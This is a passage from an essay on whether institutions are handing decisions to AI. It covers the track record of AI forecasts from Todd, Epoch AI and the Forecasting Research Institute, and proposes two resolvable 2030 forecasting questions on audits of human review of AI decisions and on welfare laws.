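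This comparison works only if the councils would have changed in the same way without automation. A council whose residents were already losing interest might be more willing to automate, and researchers would then wrongly attribute that loss of interest to the software. They could check by asking people who didn't object why they hadn't. Silence is a sign of public quiet if people thought nobody would read their objections, but not if they agreed with the plan.

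### How far to trust forecasts

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) and the general public missed by the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd was more optimistic than most, but he predicted that models would reach only 32% on a hard mathematics benchmark by the end of the year, and they had reached 94% by September.

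Earlier forecasts did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that most median forecasts for that year were fairly close, although the one for a test of hacking skills was 20 percentage points too low. On a test of simple computer tasks, forecasters expected 60% and the best result was 72.6%. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters with subject experts on 38 questions from a 2022 tournament that covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI. The two groups were about equally accurate. Perhaps the experts' advantage in Todd's comparison is limited to AI, or appeared only once progress sped up.

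The misses Todd counted are not independent. If AI improves faster than expected, forecasts of test scores and of revenue will both be too low, so a long list of misses may reflect a single surprise. Adding the same correction to every forecast about AI and society would be a mistake.

These forecasts are also mostly about what AI can do and what companies earn, while the quiet-civilization claim depends more on what institutions do with AI. Capabilities and earnings can grow much faster than institutions change, just as programmers' output of code grew faster than their releases. Todd's results give good reason to expect that machines will be ready to take over decisions sooner than most people think, but much less reason to expect that councils and courts will hand those decisions over as soon, or that people will stop arguing if they do.

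### Two questions for 2030

Forecasters could start building a record on institutions by answering questions whose outcomes will be hard to dispute. These two would have answers by the start of 2030.

1. Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2029, will the national audit office of any OECD country publish a test in which officials checked an AI system's decisions on individual benefit, tax or immigration cases, with errors planted in at least 100 files? The possible answers are that no office does, that officials caught fewer than half of the errors, or that they caught at least half. If several offices publish tests, the earliest one counts.
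2. On 31 December 2029, will any G20 country have a national law in force that lets an AI system refuse someone a welfare benefit without giving that person the right to have an official reconsider it? A right to go to court does not count as reconsideration by an official.

The question about planted errors is meant to detect drift. A low catch rate in one country would be the first direct national evidence that formal review was no longer a real check, though it would not show that the whole world was moving the same way. If no audit office has run such a test by then, governments will have relied on human review for three more years without checking whether it works.

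The question about welfare law tests for open choice. A yes would mean that a legislature had decided people don't need a human decision-maker when the decision affects whether they can pay the rent. A no would be weaker evidence, because the benefits agency left 87% of its decisions, by value, unreviewed without any change in the law.
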